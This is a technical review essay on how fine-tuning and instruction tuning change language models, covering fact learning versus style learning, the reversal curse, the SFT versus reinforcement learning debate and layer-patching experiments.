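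### How the wording of a test changes the score

How much a model seems to have learned can depend on how it is tested. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, a model with 410 million parameters learned the capitals of invented countries from statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". It gave the right capital 99.5% of the time when prompted with the start of that statement, but never when prompted with a list entry, "- Capital of X:".

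A model that had practised five forms of request beforehand got 97.7% right on the list entry, which wasn't one of the five. The first model still scored zero when trained four times as long.

Most of the difference in accuracy came from the last few words before the answer. In a related run that taught five kinds of fact together, ending the list entry with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. A researcher who tested only with colons would have concluded that the training had failed.

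### Numbers, personas and larger sets of facts

Gemini learned numerical facts less well than categorical ones, and the difference was especially large after training on articles. Its wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but weren't close. For example, one model answered 912 instead of 578 when asked how many people donated to a legal defence campaign. Emotional facts were usually at least as easy to learn as categorical ones. Zhao and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for the trouble with numbers.

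Part of the gap may arise because a number has to be right in every digit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted random codes in the fine-tuning data of a small Qwen model and measured how many bits of each code the adapter stored. After 12 presentations, it had stored fairly similar shares of short and long codes: 82% of a two-digit code (5.4 of 6.6 bits) and 72% of an eight-digit one (18.9 of 26.4 bits).

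The chance of a correct answer depends on the bits still missing, though. With 1.2 bits missing from a two-digit code, the model gives the right code a probability of about 2^−1.2, or 44%. With 7.5 bits missing from an eight-digit code, the probability is about 1 in 180. Both figures are rough because the stored bits are averages over many codes. On a test that requires the whole code, the model would therefore appear to have learned almost nothing about the longer ones. Gemini's numbers were much shorter than eight digits, so this probably explains only part of its difficulty. A categorical fact also leaves more room than a number for a lucky guess or an acceptable paraphrase.

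As Zhao and colleagues increased the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, accuracy fell, roughly following a power law. They increased the training text in proportion and added more passes, so each fact got at least as much training as before. The cost limited them to one run for each of the larger settings, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

The subject of the facts made little difference. Gemini learned that it was a park ranger who knew over 750 miles of trails in Yosemite no more easily than it learned comparable facts about real or fictional subjects. This counts against the idea that a model learns a tone more easily than facts about the outside world because the tone concerns its own behavior. The result is the most direct evidence for Zhao and colleagues' claim, but because the persona details were also facts, it shows only that facts about the model and facts about the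 world are equally hard to learn, not that styles and facts are.

Gemini did poorly at using new facts in reasoning, whatever the training format. Training on worked reasoning problems gave the best reasoning scores, but they were still low, and it made models worse at answering direct questions.

Some of the reasoning problems may not have made it clear that the new fact was needed. In one example from the training data, the user asks how many members of the Australian parliament a High Commissioner might aim to meet in four years. The worked answer cites an invented diplomat who met 107 of them, but a person could give a sensible answer without having heard of the diplomat. The check that put the facts in the prompt doesn't fully rule this out, because including a fact there also signals that it is relevant. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

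### Counting the bits

Of these factors, only the amount of material has a natural unit, the bit. The calculation that gave 13 bits for Benedict's location gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for a fact with 1,000 equally likely answers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone carries about 5 bits, enough to choose among 32 equally likely tones.

| What the model has to learn | Calculation | Bits |
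|---|---|---|
| One of ten tones | log₂ 10 | 3.3 |
| One of 32 tones | log₂ 32 | 5 |
| The winner of a 32-team tournament | log₂ 32 | 5 |
| 20 facts, each with 1,000 possible answers | 20 × 9.97 | about 200 |
| 200 such facts | 200 × 9.97 | about 2,000 |
| 4,000 such facts | 4,000 × 9.97 | about 40,000 |

By this count, learning who won a tournament is no harder than learning a tone, which fits the series that began with British English. But the usual comparison is between one tone and hundreds or thousands of facts, and 4,000 facts carry about 8,000 times as much information as the tone.

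The tone also got far more training text per bit than the facts did. Each tone model trained on 200,000 characters, or about 40,000 for each of the tone's 5 bits. In the grid, each fact got 10,000 characters, or about 1,000 per bit if it had 1,000 possible answers.

Even an adapter, which has far fewer parameters than the full model, should have enough capacity. Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorise random tokens and found that they stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a very small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen 2.5. They estimate that an adapter with about 40 million parameters, typical for a 7-billion-parameter model, could hold around 80 million bits. The 4,000 facts would take up 0.05% of that.

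Yet adapters seem to fill up much sooner in practice. Back and colleagues taught adapters lists of invented names and phone numbers. Recall fell as the lists grew, and the decline began with shorter lists for adapters of lower rank (a setting that controls the size of LoRA's added matrices). The lists had at most about 20,000 tokens, which would amount to only 340,000 bits even if every token had been chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000. By Tan and colleagues' figures, a rank-2 adapter covering all the linear layers of such a model should hold about 10 million bits. But Tan and colleagues trained for thousands of steps specifically to fill their adapters, so the limit that Back and colleagues found probably comes from how well training uses the space.

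The count also leaves out several other things, most importantly what the model has already learned. A tone takes only 5 bits because Gemini learned what sarcasm is in pre-training, so fine-tuning only has to select it. A publisher's house style with 300 arbitrary choices between two spellings would take 300 bits, more than the 200 bits for 20 facts. A fact likewise takes 10 bits only if the model has already learned about the subject and the 1,000 candidate answers. An unfamiliar name would take more bits, and an answer to which the model already gives a fairly high probability would take fewer.

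The count also doesn't measure whether the model can use what it has stored. The same invented facts carry the same number of bits in an article as in a question-answer pair, but Gemini learned them much better from the pairs.

### Whether the results depend on LoRA or on Gemini

Zhao and colleagues used only LoRA, and only models from the Gemini 1.5 family. Training all the weights might narrow the gap by itself. But Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* describes research by Thinking Machines Lab in which correctly configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The configuration mattered in Tan and colleagues' tests on a very small model: full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a large adapter 3.40, and a small adapter attached only to the attention layers 2.03.

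The effect of the training format, at least, doesn't depend on LoRA. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained on either one statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They graded answers to new questions in two ways. The strict grade required the right answer, while the lenient one also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact. A large difference between the grades means a model can repeat the fact but not use it.

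The lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Both results held for LoRA on two sizes of Qwen3 and for full fine-tuning on the smaller one. More training on the repeated statements didn't consistently help with questions that required using the fact.

Results from Llama and Qwen models support the finding about training format, and Back and colleagues' results with phone lists support the finding about amount. These studies provide no such support for the comparison between personas and the outside world, which is most directly relevant to whether styles and facts differ in kind.

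### Whether the factors remove the difference

A more serious objection is that some of these factors may simply be what makes facts hard to learn. But developers can change the training format by turning articles into question-answer pairs, and researchers can change the test by asking about a fact in several wordings. Any part of the gap that disappears after these changes came from how the experiments were designed, and that part looks large when the training material is articles.

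Adding facts usually means teaching a model more information than adding a style does. A thousand more sarcastic replies still teach one tone, but a thousand facts carry a thousand times as much information as one. Comparing a tone with a handful of facts holds the amount equal and fairly tests whether the two differ in kind, but few people fine-tune a model to teach it so few facts. Zhao and colleagues are probably right that no sharp boundary separates styles from facts, since some styles are large and arbitrary and some single facts are worth knowing. In most practical cases, though, facts come in large, unrelated sets and styles don't, so a typical attempt to add knowledge would be harder than teaching a style even with the best format and a fair test.

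Their experiments also don't test the improvement on new tasks that makes instruction tuning so useful. The models trained on tone answered new prompts in the tone they had practised, which is ordinary learning and not generalisation to new tasks. Facts transfer even less, because you can't work out how many countries a referee worked in from how many yellow cards he showed. The grid also includes no skill such as translation or arithmetic, so it can't show whether fine-tuning teaches a new skill as easily as a tone that Gemini could already produce on request.

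## Whether instruction tuning adds abilities or only makes them easier to reach

The large gains on new tasks may come from abilities that instruction tuning adds, or from abilities the model already had from pre-training, which is the surfacing view. If tuning does add abilities, we still need to explain why it teaches skills more easily than facts.

Adding an ability is hard to distinguish from making one easier to reach. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, whether it has the ability depends on the standard used. Researchers have therefore looked at how much of the gain they can get from something simpler, such as a better output format.

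### Guessing in the right format

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and one or two solved examples. In some runs, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of allowed labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. In other runs, they kept the definitions but used examples whose answers were wrong but in the right format.

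Models trained with the reduced definitions scored almost the same as models trained with the full ones. Wrong examples made almost no difference with up to 50 training instances per task and only a slight difference at 200.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with a program that picks an allowed label at random. On classification tasks, the untuned T5 gave an allowed label 27% of the time and the correct one 12.8% of the time. After training on a single instance of each task, those figures rose to 97% and 43%. Random guessing scored 42.6%. With 200 instances per task, the model was correct 52% of the time, so random guessing could account for about 30 points of its 39-point gain.

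Guessing can't explain the gains on tasks where the model has to write text, though. The models could also still identify the task another way, because those with reduced definitions saw two solved examples and those with wrong examples had the definition. FLAN did much worse when its tuning data had no instructions, probably because its prompts had no solved examples to make up for the missing instructions. Kung and Peng's results therefore show that definitions and examples can largely replace each other, but not that models ignore both.

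They later repeated the test on LLaMA 7B. It scored 59.2% on classification after training with full definitions and 56.6% with reduced ones. Definitions still mattered little, but both scores were well above random guessing. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with general instruction tuning but no training on this collection. Reducing the definitions at test time lowered its score on written tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca was using them.

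For small models on classification tasks, most of the measured gain may come from better-formatted answers. If so, the gap between improvement on new tasks and gains in factual knowledge is smaller than the scores suggest. The larger models gained more than formatting can explain.

### Reasoning keeps improving after the format is right

If tuning mainly teaches a format, scores should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on base models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They tuned each model on one kind of task at a time, starting with 100 examples and adding more until the data ran out.

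| Task | Largest training set | Test |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 | GSM8K |
| Questions that need two facts in sequence | 2,700 | held-out questions from the same set |
| Programming | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Following instructions | 5,000 or 15,000, from two datasets | IFEval |

Scores rose roughly as a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, so a model that scores 20% with 100 examples would score 36% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. The relation can hold only over a limited range, because no score can exceed 100%. The fit was more consistent for mathematics, programming and two-step questions than for following instructions. Models that started better stayed ahead as the training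 sets grew.

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes in wrong answers from Llama 3 8B and 70B. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full training set. The same pattern of improvement appeared on GSM1k, a newer set of problems similar to GSM8K, so memorising test questions probably doesn't explain the gains.

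They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and compared it with a copy tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of GSM8K right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's response as better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's as better 0.24% of the time. This is a good reason to distrust preference ratings as evidence that a thousand examples are enough.

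These results count against the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance. It's less clear that they show new abilities, because the score would rise just as smoothly if a base model that solved a problem in one try out of ten learned to solve it in eight out of ten. The models were also tested on the kind of task they had practised, so this is ordinary learning rather than task generalisation. The study does establish that a skill keeps improving across thousands of different examples. Each example helps with problems that aren't in the data, whereas learning a thousand more facts wouldn't help a model with the next fact in that way.

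### Whether practice at reasoning helps a model take in facts

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning makes a model better at absorbing new information. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and wrote two questions about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the two-step question was who that artist's father is.

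The experiment compared the base model with a copy already trained on two-step questions about older facts. Each model then received the events in one of several ways. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| How the model got the events | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Practised, direct | Practised, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
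| Continued pre-training on the events | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on the direct questions, with answers | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The relevant event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model tuned for reasoning learns and uses new knowledge better. The evidence is strong that tuning helps a model use a fact in the prompt, since the tuned model answered 71% of the two-step questions and the base model answered 34%.

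The evidence is weaker for storing facts, because most of the practised model's lead existed before either model had seen the events. On direct questions, the lead was 24 points at the start and 16 after fine-tuning. On two-step questions, it grew only from 15 points to 18, a difference of three questions. The practised model had less room to improve, and it gained a larger share of the questions it had been missing (72% against 62% for direct questions). But 100 events are too few to conclude much from a difference of that size. The direct questions were also used in fine-tuning, so those scores measure memorisation.

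Instruction tuning seems to have improved the general skill of chaining facts together much more than it improved the storage of facts. That would widen the gap between gains on new tasks and gains in factual knowledge.

### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of tuning's effect comes from restyling. A language model processes the text so far through many layers to get a list of numbers, f(x). A final matrix W then turns this list into a score for every possible next token:

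scores = W · f(x)

Chen and colleagues left f unchanged in Llama 2's base model and trained an adjustment to W to match Llama 2 Chat's output probabilities as closely as possible. The adjusted model can choose different words, but it processes the text exactly as the base model does. They define superficial knowledge as whatever this adjustment can capture.

| Test | Size | Base | Base with adjusted last layer | Chat |
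|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| AdvBench, harmful requests that succeeded (%) | 7B | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvBench, harmful requests that succeeded (%) | 13B | 80 | 0 | 0 |

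The adjustment reproduced all of the safety gain, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods) and 58% of the gain in mathematics. The two models' probabilities differed most over the first ten or so tokens of a response, where the adjustment removed nearly all of the difference, but it removed less later in the response.

In one example, restyling got the base model to work through a problem in steps but didn't prevent an arithmetic error. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just added the three prices. With the adjusted layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and worked out the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but it added them incorrectly and got $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

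Chen and colleagues plausibly conclude that tuning also changes deeper reasoning, but the 42% of the mathematics gain that the adjustment missed may not be new ability. Laubrock found that tuning can make existing information usable through changes that begin in the early or middle layers, and an adjustment to the last layer would miss those changes. Llama 2 Chat was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't test instruction tuning alone.

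The TruthfulQA result is more relevant to facts. Most of a large gain in truthfulness came without changing how the model processes a question, which is another reason not to treat a higher factual score as evidence of new knowledge.

### The reply from task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both studies. They argue that Raghavendra and colleagues rejected a stronger claim than the hypothesis requires. Some tasks may take a lot of information to master, yet a short program can still get a pre-trained model to a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a task's complexity relative to a target score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches it.

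They object to Chen and colleagues' approach because they think the last layer is a poor place to look for superficial changes. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were longer and scored lower than their best programs. The output layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 131 million weights, so changing it isn't a small change in their sense. They also see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what can be extracted with a single matrix.

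The second reply is convincing. The first has a drawback, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial, so it's hard to see what result could refute the hypothesis. Their data fit Raghavendra and colleagues' finding fairly well, since a very short program brought a large gain and further gains required far more bits. Both groups' results suggest that the first part of a task gain comes mostly from making existing abilities easier to reach, and that the rest takes much more information from the training data.

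### A thousand worked solutions

Two studies from early 2025 found that some models need very little tuning data, even for competition mathematics. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on 817 hard problems with long, carefully checked solutions in *LIMO*. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned the same model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini in *s1*. The *s1* tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

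| Test | LIMO: before | LIMO: after | s1: before | s1: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.5 | 57.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 79.4 | 94.8 | 84.0 | 92.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48.0 | 66.7 | 49.0 | 56.6 |

The starting scores differ because the two teams tested the model differently. AIME has only 30 problems, and s1's gain is 7 of them. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's score further, to 56.7, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning.

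Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct, so the model can't have been learning mainly from correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. Training instead on all 59,000 questions they had collected raised the AIME score by just one problem. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random lowered it to 36.7%.

Ye and colleagues found that the choice of solutions could matter even more. The same starting model fell to 6.5 on AIME after training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a large public collection of problems and solutions. LIMO also improved on Chinese-language exams, although its training data had no Chinese problems. Its score on one set from the national college entrance exam rose from 72.1 to 81.0.

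Both teams accept the objection that the model had already learned the mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model gained the ability to reason in pre-training and that their examples activated it. Ye and colleagues point out that Llama 3's pre-training included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice as many as Llama 2's entire pre-training.

They also tested the objection by training Qwen 1.5 32B Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 solutions. It reached only 10.0 on AIME and 60.4 on MATH500. Alibaba changed both the pre-training data and the later tuning between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. Still, if the model had learned the mathematics from the solutions themselves, the older version should have done much better.

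This makes the improvement on tasks look less like learning from scratch. It also makes the contrast with facts less surprising, because 817 examples stating unfamiliar facts would have no comparable knowledge in the model to activate.

### Practising search on an arithmetic game

Even if the mathematics was already in the model, training on worked solutions may have added a way of using it. Muennighoff and colleagues took the most common of up to 64 answers from the untuned Qwen model, and it still did worse than s1, the model tuned on the solutions. So the tuning did more than make the model give its most common answer more consistently.

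*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because its experiments started from base models and varied what the examples contained. One training set had about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger Qwen model. Another had the same problems but kept only the final step-by-step solutions. A third used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The reasoning for Countdown has plenty of trial and error, backtracking and checking, but no algebra, code or science.

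The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics, full reasoning | Mathematics, final solutions only | Countdown, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |

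Training on Countdown raised competition mathematics scores far more than training on final solutions to real mathematics problems did. It also raised the science score by nine points, though the training included no science. Most likely, the model learned to search for an answer and check it, then applied this to what it already knew.

That procedure wasn't enough by itself. InternLM 2.5 20B, which started out weaker in mathematics, rose only from 1.7 to 2.3 on AIME after training on Countdown. Qwen3 1.7B gained little or nothing from the full mathematics set, and its responses stayed long, as if it had copied the look of careful reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough prior knowledge for the procedure to work.

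Generalisation also took repeated passes through the data. After one pass, Qwen3 14B had improved a lot at mathematics but little elsewhere, and had become worse at following instructions. Scores on the other tests often fell before they recovered. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave an AIME score of 61.7, compared with 48.0 for a single pass through 20,000. Some reports that fine-tuning doesn't generalise may therefore come from stopping training too early.

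Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. The base model could presumably backtrack sometimes, so tuning may have made it do so regularly. But regular backtracking lets the model solve problems it almost never solved before, in subjects missing from the training data. Describing this as easier access is therefore partly accurate but understates the change.

This habit helps less with facts, because searching can't produce a birthplace that the weights don't contain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and concluded that longer reasoning isn't yet an effective way to improve their answers on tasks that depend heavily on factual knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many stored facts, but they compared reasoning with answering directly. Some reasoning may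 be enough to recover the facts a model has stored, and more may not help. If so, training on reasoning data would improve newer models' performance on tasks more than their recall of facts, widening the gap between the two.

### Changing the rules of a trained task

A model that has learned a skill should be able to apply it when the rules change slightly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), using Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

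Chu and colleagues took a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trained it further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the success rate for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
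| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse on every version, and on text navigation it cut a high score to nearly zero. If instruction tuning generally had this effect, its gains on new tasks would be hard to explain. But reinforcement learning still needed SFT first, because without it the base model gave long, rambling responses that couldn't earn a reward, and no run improved.

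In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and traced it to the prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. After training on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", models kept using those words when the prompt called for numbers. The researchers then tested a version that called for numbers but scored the old words as correct, and the models did about as well as on the original puzzle. The models could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the sentence that explained the commands.

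The loss gives a reason for this. A sentence that is the same in every training example doesn't help predict the correct response, so training never rewards the model for using it. When Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each example and defined those words in the prompt, the models handled unfamiliar commands much better. Larger grids and extra boxes were still difficult, but adding worked reasoning to the training responses helped a lot. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks.

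The dispute has continued in 2026. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images, still assumes that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when SFT generalises poorly, the cause may be unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of the method.

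Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that comparisons between reinforcement learning and SFT usually give reinforcement learning more data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times (eight in their setup), while an SFT dataset often has one solution per problem. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and averaged its scores on twelve tests in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem scored lower than reinforcement learning, but SFT with as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found (about 39,000) came close. SFT matched reinforcement learning when it used as many solutions as the total number of attempts (about 138,000), even though most of these had wrong final answers. SFT on a mix of data from two models did better than reinforcement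 learning.

That doesn't mean developers could skip reinforcement learning, because 90% of the best mix came from a copy of the model that had already been through it. SFT may have only passed on what that copy had learned through reinforcement learning.

Formatting also affects these averages. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2, the reinforcement-learning model 45.7, and one of the SFT models 1.1. Random guessing would get about 10, so that SFT model must have rarely given its answer in a format that could be scored. If the average weights all twelve tests equally, MMLU-Pro alone accounts for 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning gained.

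Lin and colleagues' result is probably the most useful of these for understanding instruction tuning. Chu and colleagues trained on one task with one fixed set of rules, whereas FLAN's tuning data varied both the tasks and the instructions, so the model had to use the instruction to identify the task. SFT can teach a skill that transfers to new tasks, but a model trained on a narrow dataset may be able to use that skill only under the instruction it was trained on.

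## Whether new facts are missing or stored where reasoning cannot use them

A fine-tuned model can recite a new fact perfectly and still be unable to reason with it. The Gemini models had this trouble with invented facts, whatever form their training material took. Training may create only a narrow link from one kind of prompt to one answer, so that the information needed for reasoning is missing. Or the information may be in the weights, but stored where the model's reasoning doesn't use it. If the information is missing, the training data would have to supply more, but if it is already stored, changing how the model retrieves it might be enough.

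### Facts learned in one direction

The simplest test needs hardly any reasoning. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". One set of 30 facts always gave the name first, and another 30 always gave the description first. A third set gave each fact in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. Every fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions in new wordings.

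| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is low partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word. For the zeros, Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned the reversed fact too weakly to output it. When the prompt gave the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so the fact seems to be missing, at least in this direction.

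This happens because, when the name comes first, the loss rewards the model for predicting the description from the name but never for predicting the name from the description. The model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so it doesn't lack the logic.

In two later studies, models learned the reverse link when training rewarded it, which supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, which scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text running both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, and they did far better on reversed questions.

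Recent models still do worse on reversed questions, but the gap is much smaller than in earlier models. Of the Wikipedia facts that GPT-5 had stored, Calderon and colleagues found that it recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2 points. On multiple-choice versions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

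That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose the question is which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of four options. A model that can recall the club from the band, but not the band from the club, can still answer correctly by checking where each of the four bands first played. Popular Wikipedia facts also probably appear in pre-training data in both orders, so the model could learn both directions without having to infer one from the other.

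### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, more systematically compared the two ways of giving a model facts. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt included only a random eighth of the documents. They asked the same questions both ways and took the most probable option as the model's answer.

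On the invented celebrities from the reversal experiment, the model was almost perfect with the documents in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, which is about what the untuned model scored. The tuned model did worse because it always chose wrong names that training had taught it to produce. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this learned bias as well as a missing link between the facts.

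Lampinen and colleagues' largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. The model might read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to infer that gruds are rony. Again, putting the documents in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning for reversals and for inferences like this one. But fine-tuning alone did beat chance on reversals in this dataset. The researchers suggest that related facts help. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which helps it connect eagles back to birds.

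Putting the documents in the prompt does not always work better than fine-tuning. When the only fact in the training set about a category was which broader category it belonged to, the model did poorly with both methods. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, for example on two-step inferences. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the prompt much less useful.

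Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on a skill. They invented rules for transforming formulas, somewhat like the rules for derivatives, and trained the model on only some combinations of them. It did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Fine-tuning therefore taught rules that the model could recombine, although the same kind of training taught comparisons that it often couldn't reverse. This is one of the few studies to test both a procedure and a set of facts. The two results aren't on the same scale, though, because the formula test gave partial credit for overlap with the right answer.

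### Chaining two new facts

These comparisons show that the model can do the reasoning when it reads the facts, but they don't show what happened to the facts it learned in training. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for those facts inside the network.

The facts came from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before training, the six base models correctly answered between 3.8% and 6% of a sample of the questions. This suggests that most of the facts were new to the models, though it is a weaker check than repeated questioning. One training question asked which gene or protein is expressed in embryo (IGFBP3), and another asked which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). The test question, which was not in the training data, asked which drug targets the gene or protein expressed in embryo. To answer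 it directly, the model has to find IGFBP3 internally and use it to look up the drug.

Dai and colleagues trained each model with LoRA on 1,000 facts at once, for 50 passes. The table shows the fraction of questions about the biomedical facts that were answered correctly. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Direct recall | Chained question | Chained, told to write out the steps | Chained, after the best patch |
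|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.998 | 0.078 | 0.132 | 0.440 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.997 | 0.114 | 0.288 | 0.542 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.390 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.986 | 0.182 | not reported | 0.458 |

Results for the academic facts were similar. Qwen 2.5 7B recalled 98.2% of them but answered only 6.8% of the chained questions. The number of facts made little difference beyond the smallest set. With 100 to 10,000 facts, Qwen 2.5 3B recalled nearly all of them but answered at most 18% of the chained questions.

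A second kind of test question, which asked what two entities have in common, such as the protein that carries two particular drugs, was much easier. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 77.4% of these correctly. But the training data already paired each drug with that protein, so the model could do well by repeating a memorised answer, which makes chaining the better test of whether it can use a fact.

### Copying a representation from one layer to another

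A language model builds up a representation of each token as it passes through the layers. Dai and colleagues tested whether the representation from one layer would be more useful in another, with a method they call self-patching:

1. Run the tuned model on the chained question and save the representation of the first entity ("embryo") after every layer.
2. Run the question again, but at one layer replace that representation with the one saved from a different layer.
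3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

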